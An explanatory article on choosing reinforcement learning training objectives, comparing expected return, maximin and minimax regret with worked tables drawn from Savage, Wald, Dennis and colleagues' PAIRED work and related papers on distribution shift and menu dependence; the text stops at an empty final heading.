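# Regret versus score as the training objective in reinforcement learning

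## Score, regret and three rules for choosing a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The return, or score, is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

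Part of that averaging is over luck within one environment, such as a wheel slipping or a card turning up. The rest is over differences between environments, and here the designer can choose among three aims. Training can aim for a high average score across environments, a decent score in the worst of them, or, under the regret objective, a score in every environment that is close to the best possible there.

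### Levels and regret

Designers often cannot list all the environments an agent may meet, let alone say how common each one is. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The designer knows that the objects can lie in many positions, even on top of one another, but may not know which arrangements are typical. The paper therefore uses an underspecified environment, which fixes the rules but leaves some parameters free. In a maze, the free parameters might be the positions of the walls and the goal.

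A level, written θ, is one complete setting of those parameters, such as one maze layout. In Dennis and colleagues' formal definition, the parameters may change at every time step, as with a series of pushes on a simulated robot, and θ stands for the whole series. V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. The expectation is only over randomness within the level, so a policy has one value for each level.

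The regret of a policy in a level is

G(π; θ) = [max over π′ of V(π′; θ)] − V(π; θ),

that is, the best expected return any policy could get in the level, minus the expected return this policy gets there. A score of 40 means a regret of 1 in a maze where the best possible score is 41, and a regret of 60 in a maze where it is 100. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly where no other policy would do better. The maximum applies within a single level, so a different policy may set the benchmark in each one.

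The name "regret" can mislead because it suggests an emotion. Savage (1972), the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), defines the same quantity for any choice under uncertainty: the most a person could have earned in the actual state of the world, minus what the person's act earns there. Savage called it "loss" because "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion", and he worried that readers would suppose the person always finds out how much more another act would have earned. Psychologists and economists do study regret as a feeling, and how the fear of it affects people's choices, but the definition above doesn't involve feelings. Regret matters to whoever trains or evaluates the policy, even if the agent never learns its value.

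One of Savage's examples shows how the subtraction removes gains and losses that the decision can't affect. A person must guess whether the odd coin among three is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. Whatever the guess, the person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and bonus make a difference of 30 in income between the two cases but have no effect on regret. In the same way, regret does not change merely because a level is richer or poorer than others.

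Online learning uses the word "regret" for a different quantity. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. Its cumulative regret after T rounds is the sum, over those rounds, of the best option's average payoff minus the average payoff of the option it chose. G(π; θ) instead measures how far a single policy falls short of the best policy for the level, regardless of how that policy was learned. An agent could perform badly for a million episodes, accumulate a large cumulative regret, and still finish with a policy whose regret is zero in every level. The two ideas have a common origin in the work of Savage, to whom Dennis and colleagues trace the bandit literature on worst-case regret by way of a theory of sequential decisions.

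### Choosing without knowing the level

Savage's setting carries over to reinforcement learning almost unchanged. He discusses a person who knows the expected income of each act in each state of the world but has no usable probabilities for the states. In reinforcement learning, the acts are policies, the states are levels, and the expected incomes are the values V(π; θ). Choosing a policy then means reducing each policy's row of values, one per level, to a single number.

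Suppose an agent is in one of two levels and cannot see which. It has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Score in level 1 | Score in level 2 | Average score | Worst score | Regret in level 1 | Regret in level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5.0** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | **2** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8.5 | 1.2 | 4.85 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | **1.5** |

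The best scores are 10 in level 1 and 2 in level 2. No policy in the table reaches both, because the agent can't tell whether to behave like A or B. If it could see the level, it would score 10 and 2 and have no regret in either level. The table compares only single policies. An agent that chose randomly between policies at the start of each episode could get its largest regret below 1.5.

#### Averaging

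Under the expected-return objective, the designer chooses the policy π that maximizes the sum of p(θ)V(π; θ) over all levels, where p(θ) is the probability of level θ. If the designer has measured how often each level occurs, those frequencies can serve as the probabilities. If not, an old answer is to make them equal. Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them all as equally probable. *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) traces this principle to Bernoulli in 1713 and Laplace in 1814. With equal probabilities, A has the highest expected return at 5.0, followed by C at 4.85 and B at 2.0.

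A's lead is small and depends on how the levels are weighted. If level 1 has probability p, A averages 10p, C averages 1.2 + 7.3p, and B averages 2 regardless of p. A has the highest average when p is above 4/9, C when p is between about 0.11 and 4/9, and B when p is below about 0.11.

Sinn's case for equal weights rests on two axioms. The first is that a person can rank the possible results consistently. The second, independence, is that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good. In the table, policy A gives 10 in level 1 and 0 in level 2. A reversed ticket would give 0 in level 1 and 10 in level 2. A person who has no idea which level is likelier must value the two equally, since preferring either would imply an opinion about which level is likelier. By independence, A is then worth as much as a fair coin toss between A and the reversed ticket.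 That toss gives an even chance of 10 or 0 whichever level the agent is in, so the person must value A exactly as much as a known even chance of 10 or 0.

The argument takes the list of levels for granted. Suppose the designer counts level 2 as two levels that differ only in wall colour. Equal weights now give level 1 a probability of one third, the averages become 3.33 for A, 2 for B and 3.63 for C, and the choice moves from A to C. Sinn offers a partial remedy, which is to split the probability equally among the main cases and then split each case's share equally among its subcases. That would restore the one half for level 1, provided the designer treats wall colour as a subdivision of level 2. But the designer still has to decide how to group the levels, and thousands of maze parameters allow many groupings. Each policy's worst score and largest regret stay the same however often the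 designer counts level 2.

#### Maximin

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, wanted a rule that did not depend on such weights. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea from a 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Wald held that a probability distribution over the states of the world might not exist, or that the statistician might not know it. For those cases he proposed the choice whose greatest expected loss is smallest. In 1945 he recast the problem as a game against Nature. He conceded that Nature does not actually want to hurt the statistician, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since nobody knows what Nature has chosen.

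Wald used "loss" to mean negative income, so minimizing the greatest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest score. The objective is therefore called maximin, and it means choosing π so that the minimum of V(π; θ) over all levels is as large as possible. In the table, the maximin choice is B, which scores 2 in both levels. However, an agent that follows B in level 1 scores 2 when A would have scored 10. In return, B only protects it from a lower score in level 2, where it could get at most 2.

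#### Minimax regret

Savage arrived at his version of the rule while explaining Wald's. He wrote a long review of the 1950 book, which appeared in 1951, shortly after Wald had died in an airplane crash. As Giocoli reports, the review states Wald's principle in terms of

L(a, s) = [max over a′ of I(a′, s)] − I(a, s),

where I(a, s) is the expected income from act a in state s. This is regret under another name. Savage had taken it for Wald's own meaning, and he explains in his book how the mistake came about. The problems that Wald treated as typical were ones where the best attainable income is zero in every state, and in such problems regret and negative income are the same number. Wald told him in conversation that the version based on regret was Savage's invention. Savage thought he deserved little credit for it. Sinn names an earlier source beside him, Niehans (1948), in *Zur Preisbildungen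 bei ungewissen Erwartungen*, an article in a Swiss economics journal.

The minimax regret objective is to choose the policy π that minimizes the maximum of G(π; θ) over all levels. Here that policy is C, because its largest regret is 1.5, compared with 2 for A and 8 for B. C is not the best policy in either level, and it comes second on both of the other measures.

Savage preferred regret to negative income because maximin on income can ignore free and nearly perfect evidence. In his example, the owner of a ladder suspects that it is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit in either case. Using it brings 1 unit if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. Maximin favours throwing it away, since the worst result is −1 rather than −10, and this may be sensible caution. But suppose the owner can first run a free test that passes every sound ladder and one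 defective ladder in a hundred. Following the test gives an expected result of 1 if the ladder is sound and −1.09 if it is defective. Since −1.09 is worse than −1, maximin still favours throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows. Savage called this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Minimax regret favours following the test, which has a regret of at most 0.09, compared with 2 for throwing away a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one.

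The example matters for reinforcement learning because agents also gather information as they act. A policy can explore a little and then decide. Under maximin, this ability may not improve a policy's ranking if one level is so poor that no information could improve the score there.

Savage also offered a positive argument for the rule, in which probabilities play a different role. Suppose the members of a group must act together but disagree about which state of the world is likely. Each member can work out how far a proposed act falls short of the act he or she thinks best. Minimax regret then chooses the act that makes the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible. If one engineer is sure of level 1 in the table and another is sure of level 2, the first gives up 1.5 points under policy C and the second gives up 0.8. Under policy A the second would give up 2, and under policy B the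 first would give up 8. C is easy to defend as a compromise, though Savage admitted that the procedure is undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or fifty do.

### What the rules assume about probabilities

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies criteria for decisions like these axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues use Milnor's terminology to classify training methods. Domain randomization, which draws levels uniformly at random regardless of what the policy can already do, corresponds to Laplace's principle. Training against an adversary that picks the levels where the current policy scores lowest corresponds to Wald's. PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' own method, uses an adversary that looks for high-regret levels and corresponds to Savage's.

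Averaging therefore needs a probability for every level, either measured or set by a convention about ignorance. Maximin and minimax regret need a list of the possible levels but no probabilities, so a level's effect on the choice doesn't depend on how likely it is. In the early 1950s, Savage illustrated the problem with an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting the bet and declining it have the same largest regret, the stake, so minimax regret gives no reason to prefer either. Yet Savage expected any reader to see that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment. He thought the rule most acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with what the serious alternatives risk, and when none of the states that count against those alternatives is close to incredible. In his 1972 preface, he went further and placed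 minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Because minimax regret leaves out the probabilities, the choice of training levels matters more. If the table had a third level in which A scored 10, B scored 10 and C scored 7, C's largest regret would rise from 1.5 to 3 while A's stayed at 2. Minimax regret would then favour A, even if the new level almost never occurred. Under averaging, a level that rare would barely change the result.

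## When measuring the shortfall changes which policy is best

Using regret instead of score can change which policy is best only when the designer looks at the worst level instead of the average, or uses regret to decide which levels the agent trains on. If the designer averages over a fixed distribution of levels, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average score.

### Averaging over fixed levels

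The proof takes one line. With p(θ) as the probability of level θ,

Σ p(θ) G(π; θ) = Σ p(θ) [max over π′ of V(π′; θ)] − Σ p(θ) V(π; θ).

The first sum on the right is the average of the best scores in the levels. It does not contain π, so it is the same for every policy. The second sum is the policy's average return. Each extra point of average return therefore lowers average regret by one point. In the earlier table of policies A, B and C, with both levels equally likely, the average best score is 6. The policies average 5, 2 and 4.85, so their average regrets are 1, 4 and 1.15, and A is best on both return and regret. Other level probabilities would change the 6, but it would still be the same for all three policies.

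*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this constant is the highest average return any single policy can reach if the agent can see which level it is in. If the agent can't see the level, the constant may be larger than this maximum, because some regret is unavoidable. For example, no policy in the table averages more than 5, so at least 1 point of each policy's average regret comes from not knowing the level. This unavoidable regret is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change the ranking.

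The argument fails when the probabilities depend on the policy. Suppose the designer judges each policy only in the level where its own regret is highest, which is level 2 for A and level 1 for B and C. The best possible score is 2 in level 2 and 10 in level 1, so regret is no longer the same constant minus the score for every policy. From best to worst, the policies rank C (8.5), B (2), A (0) by their scores in those levels, but C (1.5), A (2), B (8) by regret.

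Dennis and colleagues prove that policy-dependent probabilities of this kind can reproduce almost any decision rule. In a finite environment, any ranking of non-random policies that meets two mild conditions is equivalent to ranking them by average score, where the distribution of levels used for the average may differ from policy to policy. The ranking must never place policy A above policy B if B's worst score beats A's best, and it must treat two policies as equal if both always get the same fixed score. For minimax regret, they construct the distribution by shifting probability between a baseline and the level where the policy's regret is highest.

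In training, then, an adversary can use regret to pick the levels while the agent maximizes its score in those levels. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving the agents regret as their reward, estimated by comparison with a second agent in the same maze, but agents learned more complex behaviour from the ordinary maze reward. The researchers suspected that the regret estimate was too noisy, since the other agent's results varied for reasons the learner could not observe. The evidence is mixed, however, because the settings they selected for their tests on new mazes had the agents train on regret.

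### Adding points to every score in a level

Savage's example of the tax and the bonus showed that regret ignores gains and losses the decision can't affect. In general, if every policy's score in level θ rises by c(θ), the best score there also rises by c(θ), so each policy's regret stays the same. Every policy's average return changes by the same amount, so ranking policies by average return gives the same order as before. But the policy that maximin chooses can change, as the next table shows by adding 10 to every score in level 2.

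| Policy | Score in level 1 | Score in level 2 | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | **10.0** | **10** | 2 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 7.0 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 8.5 | 11.2 | 9.85 | 8.5 | **1.5** |

Averaging still selects A and minimax regret still selects C, but maximin now selects A instead of B. The agent's abilities and the effects of its actions have not changed. Maximin selected B before because level 2 was the lowest-scoring level and B did best there. The extra 10 points in level 2 make level 1 the lowest-scoring level, and A does best there.

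Maximin and minimax regret agree when the best achievable score is the same in every level. If that score is M, a policy's regret in a level is M − V(π; θ), and its largest regret is M minus its worst score, so minimizing the largest regret maximizes the worst score. The designer can always make the best scores equal by adding points to the levels where it is lower. Maximin on the adjusted scores then selects the same policy as minimax regret on the original scores. For example, adding 8 to the original scores in level 2 gives both levels a best score of 10. The worst scores of A, B and C become 8, 2 and 8.5, so maximin now selects C.

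*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) uses this step, which it credits to Chernoff, to extend Milnor's axioms. In the paper, minimax regret and maximin share six axioms but differ partly in how they handle payments outside the agent's control. For example, a coin toss might decide whether the agent acts or instead receives a payment that may depend on the level but not on the policy. Under the independence axiom, the chance of such a payment should not change the ranking of policies. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, while maximin satisfies only a weaker version in which the payment must be the same in every level. A weakness of minimax regret is that adding a policy that is uniquely best in some level can reverse the order of the others.

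Regret is still sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the original level 2 scores by 20 raises the largest regrets of A and C to 40 and 16, while B's stays at 8, so minimax regret now selects B. The designer therefore has to decide how many points in one level matter as much as one point in another. Puppe and Schlag found a related problem in the axioms. If every possible payoff in one state is lower than every possible payoff in another, the axioms no longer single out minimax regret, because a rule that ignores one of the two states also satisfies them. This surprised them somewhat, because the regret calculation only uses differences within a state.

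### Levels where nobody can score

Maximin does the most harm when one level is poor for every policy. Puppe and Schlag mention a firm that may face a recession or a boom, where every payoff in the recession could be lower than any payoff in the boom. With the numbers from their main example, one plan earns 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and the other earns 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second plan, which gains 1 in the recession and gives up 10 in the boom. Changing the boom payoffs does not affect maximin's choice as long as they stay above the recession payoffs. Minimax regret selects the first plan because its largest regret is 1, while the second plan's is 10. It would switch if the second plan earned 19.5 in the boom, because that plan's largest regret would then be 0.5.

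In a maze whose goal lies behind solid walls, every policy scores 0. If scores can't be negative, adding one such maze to the list gives every policy a worst score of 0, so maximin ranks an expert navigator no higher than an agent that never moves. With slightly different scores, it can rank the useless agent higher. In an example by Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two levels, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

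The same arithmetic applies when an adversary chooses the training levels. An adversary rewarded for the agent's low score gets the maximum reward from an unsolvable maze, which teaches the agent nothing. Rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret removes this incentive, because the agent's score and the best achievable score in an unsolvable maze are both 0.

Unsolvable levels are the extreme case of a more general problem. Let m be the best achievable score in the poorest level, the one where that score is lowest. No policy's worst score can be above m, so any policy that scores at least m everywhere is a perfect maximin policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for agents that can see the level, a perfect maximin policy may get, in every level outside the poorest ones, only the lowest available return that is at least m. If m = 0, it could score 0 in a level where 100 was possible.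 The objective permits such a policy, but a particular training run might still find a better one, though the team's own maximin runs in mazes failed even in ordinary levels.

Even with the unsolvable mazes removed, maximin and minimax regret can favor different policies unless the best possible score is the same in every maze. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of an episode with at most T steps scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250, the best possible score is 0.964 in a maze with a ten-step route and 0.82 in one that needs 50 steps. An agent that takes 45 steps to reach the goal in the short maze scores 0.838, so its regret is 0.126. Maximin does not penalize the extra steps, because it considers only the lowest score across mazes, and even a perfect agent scores lower than 0.838 in the long maze.

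### Noisy data in supervised learning

The same contrast appears in supervised learning. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies the case where the test data may come from any of several distributions. Each distribution corresponds to a level, and a predictor corresponds to a policy. A common approach, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the predictor's average loss under the distribution where that loss is highest, which is maximin with losses in place of scores. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the largest regret instead, measured against the best available predictor for each distribution.

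The paper's example has two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean, the loss is the squared error, and the only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss on the constant data | Loss on the coin data | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

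The coin data have a variance of 0.25, which adds 0.25 to every estimate's loss on that distribution. This noise makes the coin distribution the worst case for both estimates, so minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, which is slightly closer to the coin's mean of 0.5 but far from the other mean of 0.1. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable 0.25 and selects the other estimate, 0.3, which is only 0.2 from each mean. The noise has the same effect as a designer subtracting a constant from every score in one level.

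Noise also affects how well each method works with limited data. For squared loss and a convex class of predictors (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the sampling error in the regret guarantee can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. It can shrink this fast because regret compares two predictors on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels. This rate applies most cleanly if some predictor is close to the best under every distribution. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the worst loss of the robust method can approach its optimum much more slowly, at about 1/√n. A hundred times as much data would cut the first error by a factor of about 100 and the second by a factor of about 10.

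They also compare guarantees for normal distributions with the same mean but different variances. Apart from sampling error, the regret method's guaranteed loss under each distribution is that distribution's own variance, while the robust method's is the largest variance in the family. The guarantees differ even though, with unlimited data, both methods would select the shared mean, since it is the best estimate under every distribution.

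Agarwal and Zhang include a case where minimizing regret arguably leads to the worse choice. Three predictors have these losses under two distributions: 0 and 1 for the first, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, and 0.51 and 0.4 for the third, taking a small constant in their example to be 0.01. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second predictor. Compared with the third, its loss is 0.01 lower under the first distribution and 0.5 higher under the second. Minimizing the worst loss selects the third, which seems the sensible choice, and so does minimizing the equally weighted average. Minimax regret selects differently because the first predictor, perhaps through overfitting, has no loss under the first distribution. This gives the other two large regrets there, and the 0.01 difference between those regrets decides the choice.

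A further refinement in the paper is to divide each distribution's regret by a number that reflects how hard that regret is to estimate from the training data. When a single predictor is best under every distribution, this scaling keeps the sampling error of a distribution far from the training data from weakening the guarantee for a closer one. The definition of regret does not specify the scale, so it is a separate choice.

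Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm for finding the minimax regret solution still works by minimizing an average loss. It starts with equal weights on the distributions and fits a predictor with the lowest weighted average loss. It then raises the weights of distributions where that predictor's regret is high and fits again, so regret affects each fit only through the weights. Agarwal and Zhang show that, if mixtures of predictors count as predictors, the minimax regret solution minimizes the average loss under some set of weights.

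Finding the right weights for the levels is not always enough to find the right policy, as the table of policies A, B and C shows. An agent that follows A in about 26% of episodes and C in the rest has a regret of 1.11 in both levels, the lowest possible maximum. This mixture also has the highest average return when level 1 has probability 4/9, but so do A, C and every other mixture of the two.

### Agents that can see the level

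Much of the conflict between the three objectives disappears if the agent can see which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a policy in this setting as a rule that takes both the level and the current state as inputs. Such a policy can follow the best policy for each level when it is in that level. A single policy can therefore be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

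A policy that exactly maximizes average return is also optimal in every level with nonzero probability. If it fell short by an amount d in a level with probability p, correcting its behaviour in that level alone would raise the average by p × d, so it would not have been a maximizer. The argument doesn't apply to levels with probability zero, where the policy may do anything.

Real training is never exact, so averaging and minimax regret again give different guarantees. If a policy's average return is within ε of the maximum, its regret in a level with probability p can be as large as ε/p. With scores between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.01 of the best average may fail completely in a level that makes up 1% of training. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, which is zero here, falls short of the best possible score by at most 0.01 in any level, however rare.

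Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into an exact equivalence. When the agent can see the level, a policy is within ε of the best average return under every possible distribution of levels if and only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. The forward direction holds because a distribution can put all its probability on a single level, and the reverse holds because an average of regrets can't be larger than the largest of them. A designer who wants a policy that holds up under any future mix of the listed levels therefore needs one with low worst-case regret.

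Maximin remains the weakest of the three in this setting. The policy that is optimal on every level solves the maximin problem, but so do many poor policies if some level has a low best score. Averaging and minimax regret have the same exact solutions when every level has positive probability. Their results differ only when training is imperfect or the agent can't tell the levels apart. A network too small to store a good response to every level has the same effect as being unable to tell them apart, because both rule out the policy that would be best everywhere.

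### When success is clear-cut

Even with hidden levels, minimax regret can guarantee something that averaging can't. Dennis and colleagues consider tasks where every return counts as either a success or a failure. Successes lie between S_min and S_max, failures lie between F_min and F_max, and even the worst success beats the best failure. Their theorem has two further conditions:

- The gap between the classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of the successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread of the failures, F_max − F_min.
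- Some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares regrets with the gap, which the paper writes as C. Take the policy that always succeeds when it can. In a solvable level, its regret is at most the spread of the successes. In an unsolvable level, it is at most the spread of the failures. Both are smaller than C, so the largest regret of a minimax regret policy must be smaller than C as well. But a policy that fails in a solvable level scores at most F_max where at least S_min was possible, which gives it a regret of C or more. It can't be a minimax regret policy. (The last line of the printed proof attributes this large regret to the successful policy, evidently by mistake.)

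If all failures score 0, the condition on the gap requires the lowest success to score more than half as much as the highest. Suppose instead that successes range from 10 to 100, and that the best possible score is 100 in one level and 10 in another. One policy scores 10 in both levels. A second policy scores 100 in the first level and 0 in the second. The first policy always succeeds, but its regret in the first level is 90. The second policy's largest regret is 10, so minimax regret selects it even though it fails in a solvable level.

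The maze reward that Dennis and colleagues used does not meet the condition either. Reaching the goal earns a reward of almost 1 at best but only 0.1 on the last allowed step. Rewards for success therefore vary by about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure, which earns 0. Minimax regret might still select a successful policy in such mazes, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A fixed reward for reaching the goal, with at most a small bonus for speed, would satisfy the condition as long as discounting did not shrink the reward for slower successes too much.

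Dennis and colleagues use an example with five levels and six policies to show that averaging lacks this property. In the example, scores from 75 to 100 are successes and scores from −1 to 0 are failures.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | **25** |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **80** | 100 |
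| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **80** | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **80** | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | **80** | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | **80** | 100 |

Only A succeeds in every level, but the other five policies have higher averages when the levels are equally likely. No distribution over the levels gives A the highest average. A always averages 75, while the averages of B to F have a mean of 80, so at least one of them beats A. Minimax regret and maximin both select A. They must agree here because the best score is 100 in every level.

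This holds only if the agent has to commit to one of the six policies. If it instead picks one of B to F at random at the start of each episode, its expected score is 80 in every level and its regret is 20, lower than A's 25. Minimax regret then selects an agent that fails in one episode out of five. The theorem remains formally correct, since an expected return of 80 falls in the range for successes, but that number is an average of four successes and one failure. For the theorem to guarantee real success, the designer must either exclude such mixtures or make sure that expected returns in the success range don't include failed episodes. Raising the score for A's kind of success also works in this example. If A scored 90 in every level, its regret would be 10, lower than the mixture's 20.

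## What the shortfall is measured against

The designer has to choose a reference score, or benchmark, b(θ) for each level θ. A policy π's shortfall in that level is b(θ) − V(π; θ), where V(π; θ) is its score, and the designer looks for the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Setting b(θ) to zero everywhere gives maximin, and setting it to the best achievable score in each level gives minimax regret. The choice of benchmark affects which level counts as a policy's worst, but it never changes the order of the policies within one level, because every score there is compared with the same number.

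### Five benchmarks for the same policies

The next table compares the earlier policies A, B and C, which score (10, 0), (2, 2) and (8.5, 1.2) in the two levels, with five benchmarks. The last row assumes the designer already has a working controller that scores (9, −1). A negative shortfall means the policy beats the benchmark in both levels.

| Benchmark | Level 1 | Level 2 | Largest shortfall of A | Largest shortfall of B | Largest shortfall of C |
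|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | **−2** | −1.2 |
| Best score of the three | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | **1.5** |
| Mean score of the three | 6.83 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 4.83 | **−0.13** |
| Lowest score of the three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **−1.2** |
| Existing controller | 9 | −1 | **−1** | 7 | 0.5 |

The shortfall is usually measured against the best score, and a little evidence suggests that this works better than measuring it against zero. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, where every cost was an independent random number between 0 and 1. Minimizing the largest regret gave an average cost of 0.3286, about 4% less than the 0.3429 from minimizing the largest cost.

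The "best score" depends on what the comparison policy is allowed to know. The designer finds the best policy separately for each level, so hiding the level from the agent does not lower the benchmark. If a maze's goal is on the left, a policy that always turns left is the best one, even if it cannot see the goal. Facts hidden within a level can raise the benchmark if the comparison policy sees them. In a card game, a policy that sees the opponent's hand will beat any policy that doesn't, so using it as the benchmark counts ordinary bad luck as regret. It is usually fairer to compare the agent with a policy that sees only what the agent sees.

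The designer can also compare the agent only with policies in a chosen class, as Agarwal and Zhang did when they measured each predictor against the best one available. This avoids penalizing the agent for missing a score that no policy in the class could reach, although a single policy may still be unable to match the class's best score in every level. But a weak class makes low regret easy to achieve. If no policy in the class has enough memory to solve a long maze, they all score 0 there and have no regret.

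If the benchmark is an existing controller, a new policy whose largest shortfall is zero or less is at least as good as the controller in every level. In the table, A beats the controller by 1 point in both levels. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the benchmark is an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. Such benchmarks can block large improvements. If B were the existing controller, no policy could beat it in both levels, because B already has the best score in level 2. The designer would keep B and give up C's extra 6.5 points in level 1 to avoid losing 0.8 in level 2.

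### How an unused policy can change the choice

The best achievable score depends on which policies are available. Suppose the designer adds policy D, which scores 11 in level 1 and −5 in level 2.

| Policy | Score in level 1 | Score in level 2 | Regret in level 1 | Regret in level 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret before D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
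| C | 8.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | **1.5** |
| D | 11 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 7 | – |

D's largest regret is 7, so minimax regret does not select it. But D raises the best score in level 1 from 10 to 11, which adds 1 to the regret of every other policy there. C's largest regret is in level 1, so it rises to 2.5. A's largest regret is in level 2, so it stays at 2, and minimax regret now selects A instead of C.

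The original table already had this problem. With only A and C available, the best score in level 2 is 1.2. A's largest regret is then 1.2 and C's is 1.5, so minimax regret selects A. Adding B changes the choice to C, and adding D changes it back to A. Randomizing between policies makes the change smoother but doesn't remove it. Adding D raises A's share in the best mixture of A and C from 26% of episodes to 63%.

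Decision theorists call this menu dependence. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Savage credits the objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a shopper who switches from chicken to duck after learning that the butcher has geese. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a person who minimizes regret is indifferent between three of four actions, but when one of those three is removed, prefers one of the remaining two over the other. No single ranking of the actions can produce both choices.

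#### How far the dependence goes

Anderson and Zachary show that almost any policy can become the choice in this way. If an option is the only best one in some scenario, adding a suitable new option will make it the minimax regret choice. For example, B is the best policy in level 2. If the designer adds a policy that scores −5 in level 1 and 12 in level 2, the largest regrets become 12 for A, 10 for B, 10.8 for C and 15 for the new policy, so B wins. (The new option in the printed proof has too small an advantage to work in some tables, including this one, but a larger advantage fixes the proof.)

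This is a practical concern for Anderson and Zachary, who study infrastructure planning. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which electricity network reinforcements to start each year. If firms propose the projects, someone could propose an artificial one to tilt the choice. In one of their examples, the costs of three projects, X, Y and Z, simply add up. The planner builds only Y when all three are available, but builds both X and Y when Z is not.

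Measuring from the median option instead of the best one limits such manipulation, because one extreme option has little effect on the median. But even with the median as the benchmark, the choice depends on the menu, since adding D changes it from C to A.

Comparing the policies two at a time does not solve the problem either, because the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three policies score (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 3) in three levels. Between the first two, minimax regret selects (3, 2, 0), because it trails by at most 2 points in any level, while (0, 3, 2) trails by 3 in the first level. By the same reasoning, (0, 3, 2) beats (2, 0, 3), and (2, 0, 3) beats (3, 2, 0), so no policy beats both of the others.

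Anderson and Zachary also prove that a rule based on regret can avoid menu dependence only by using probabilities. Their proof covers any rule that minimizes a continuous function of an option's regrets, provided the function never falls when a regret rises. With at least three options, changing the cost of one can raise the regrets of two others by the same amount in any scenario. If the rule satisfies the independence condition, this must not change how it ranks those two. Each set of options that the rule ranks equally must then lie on a plane in the space of regrets, and these planes are parallel, so the rule compares weighted sums of regrets. The weights act as probabilities, so the rule amounts to minimizing average cost.

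#### Defences of the rule

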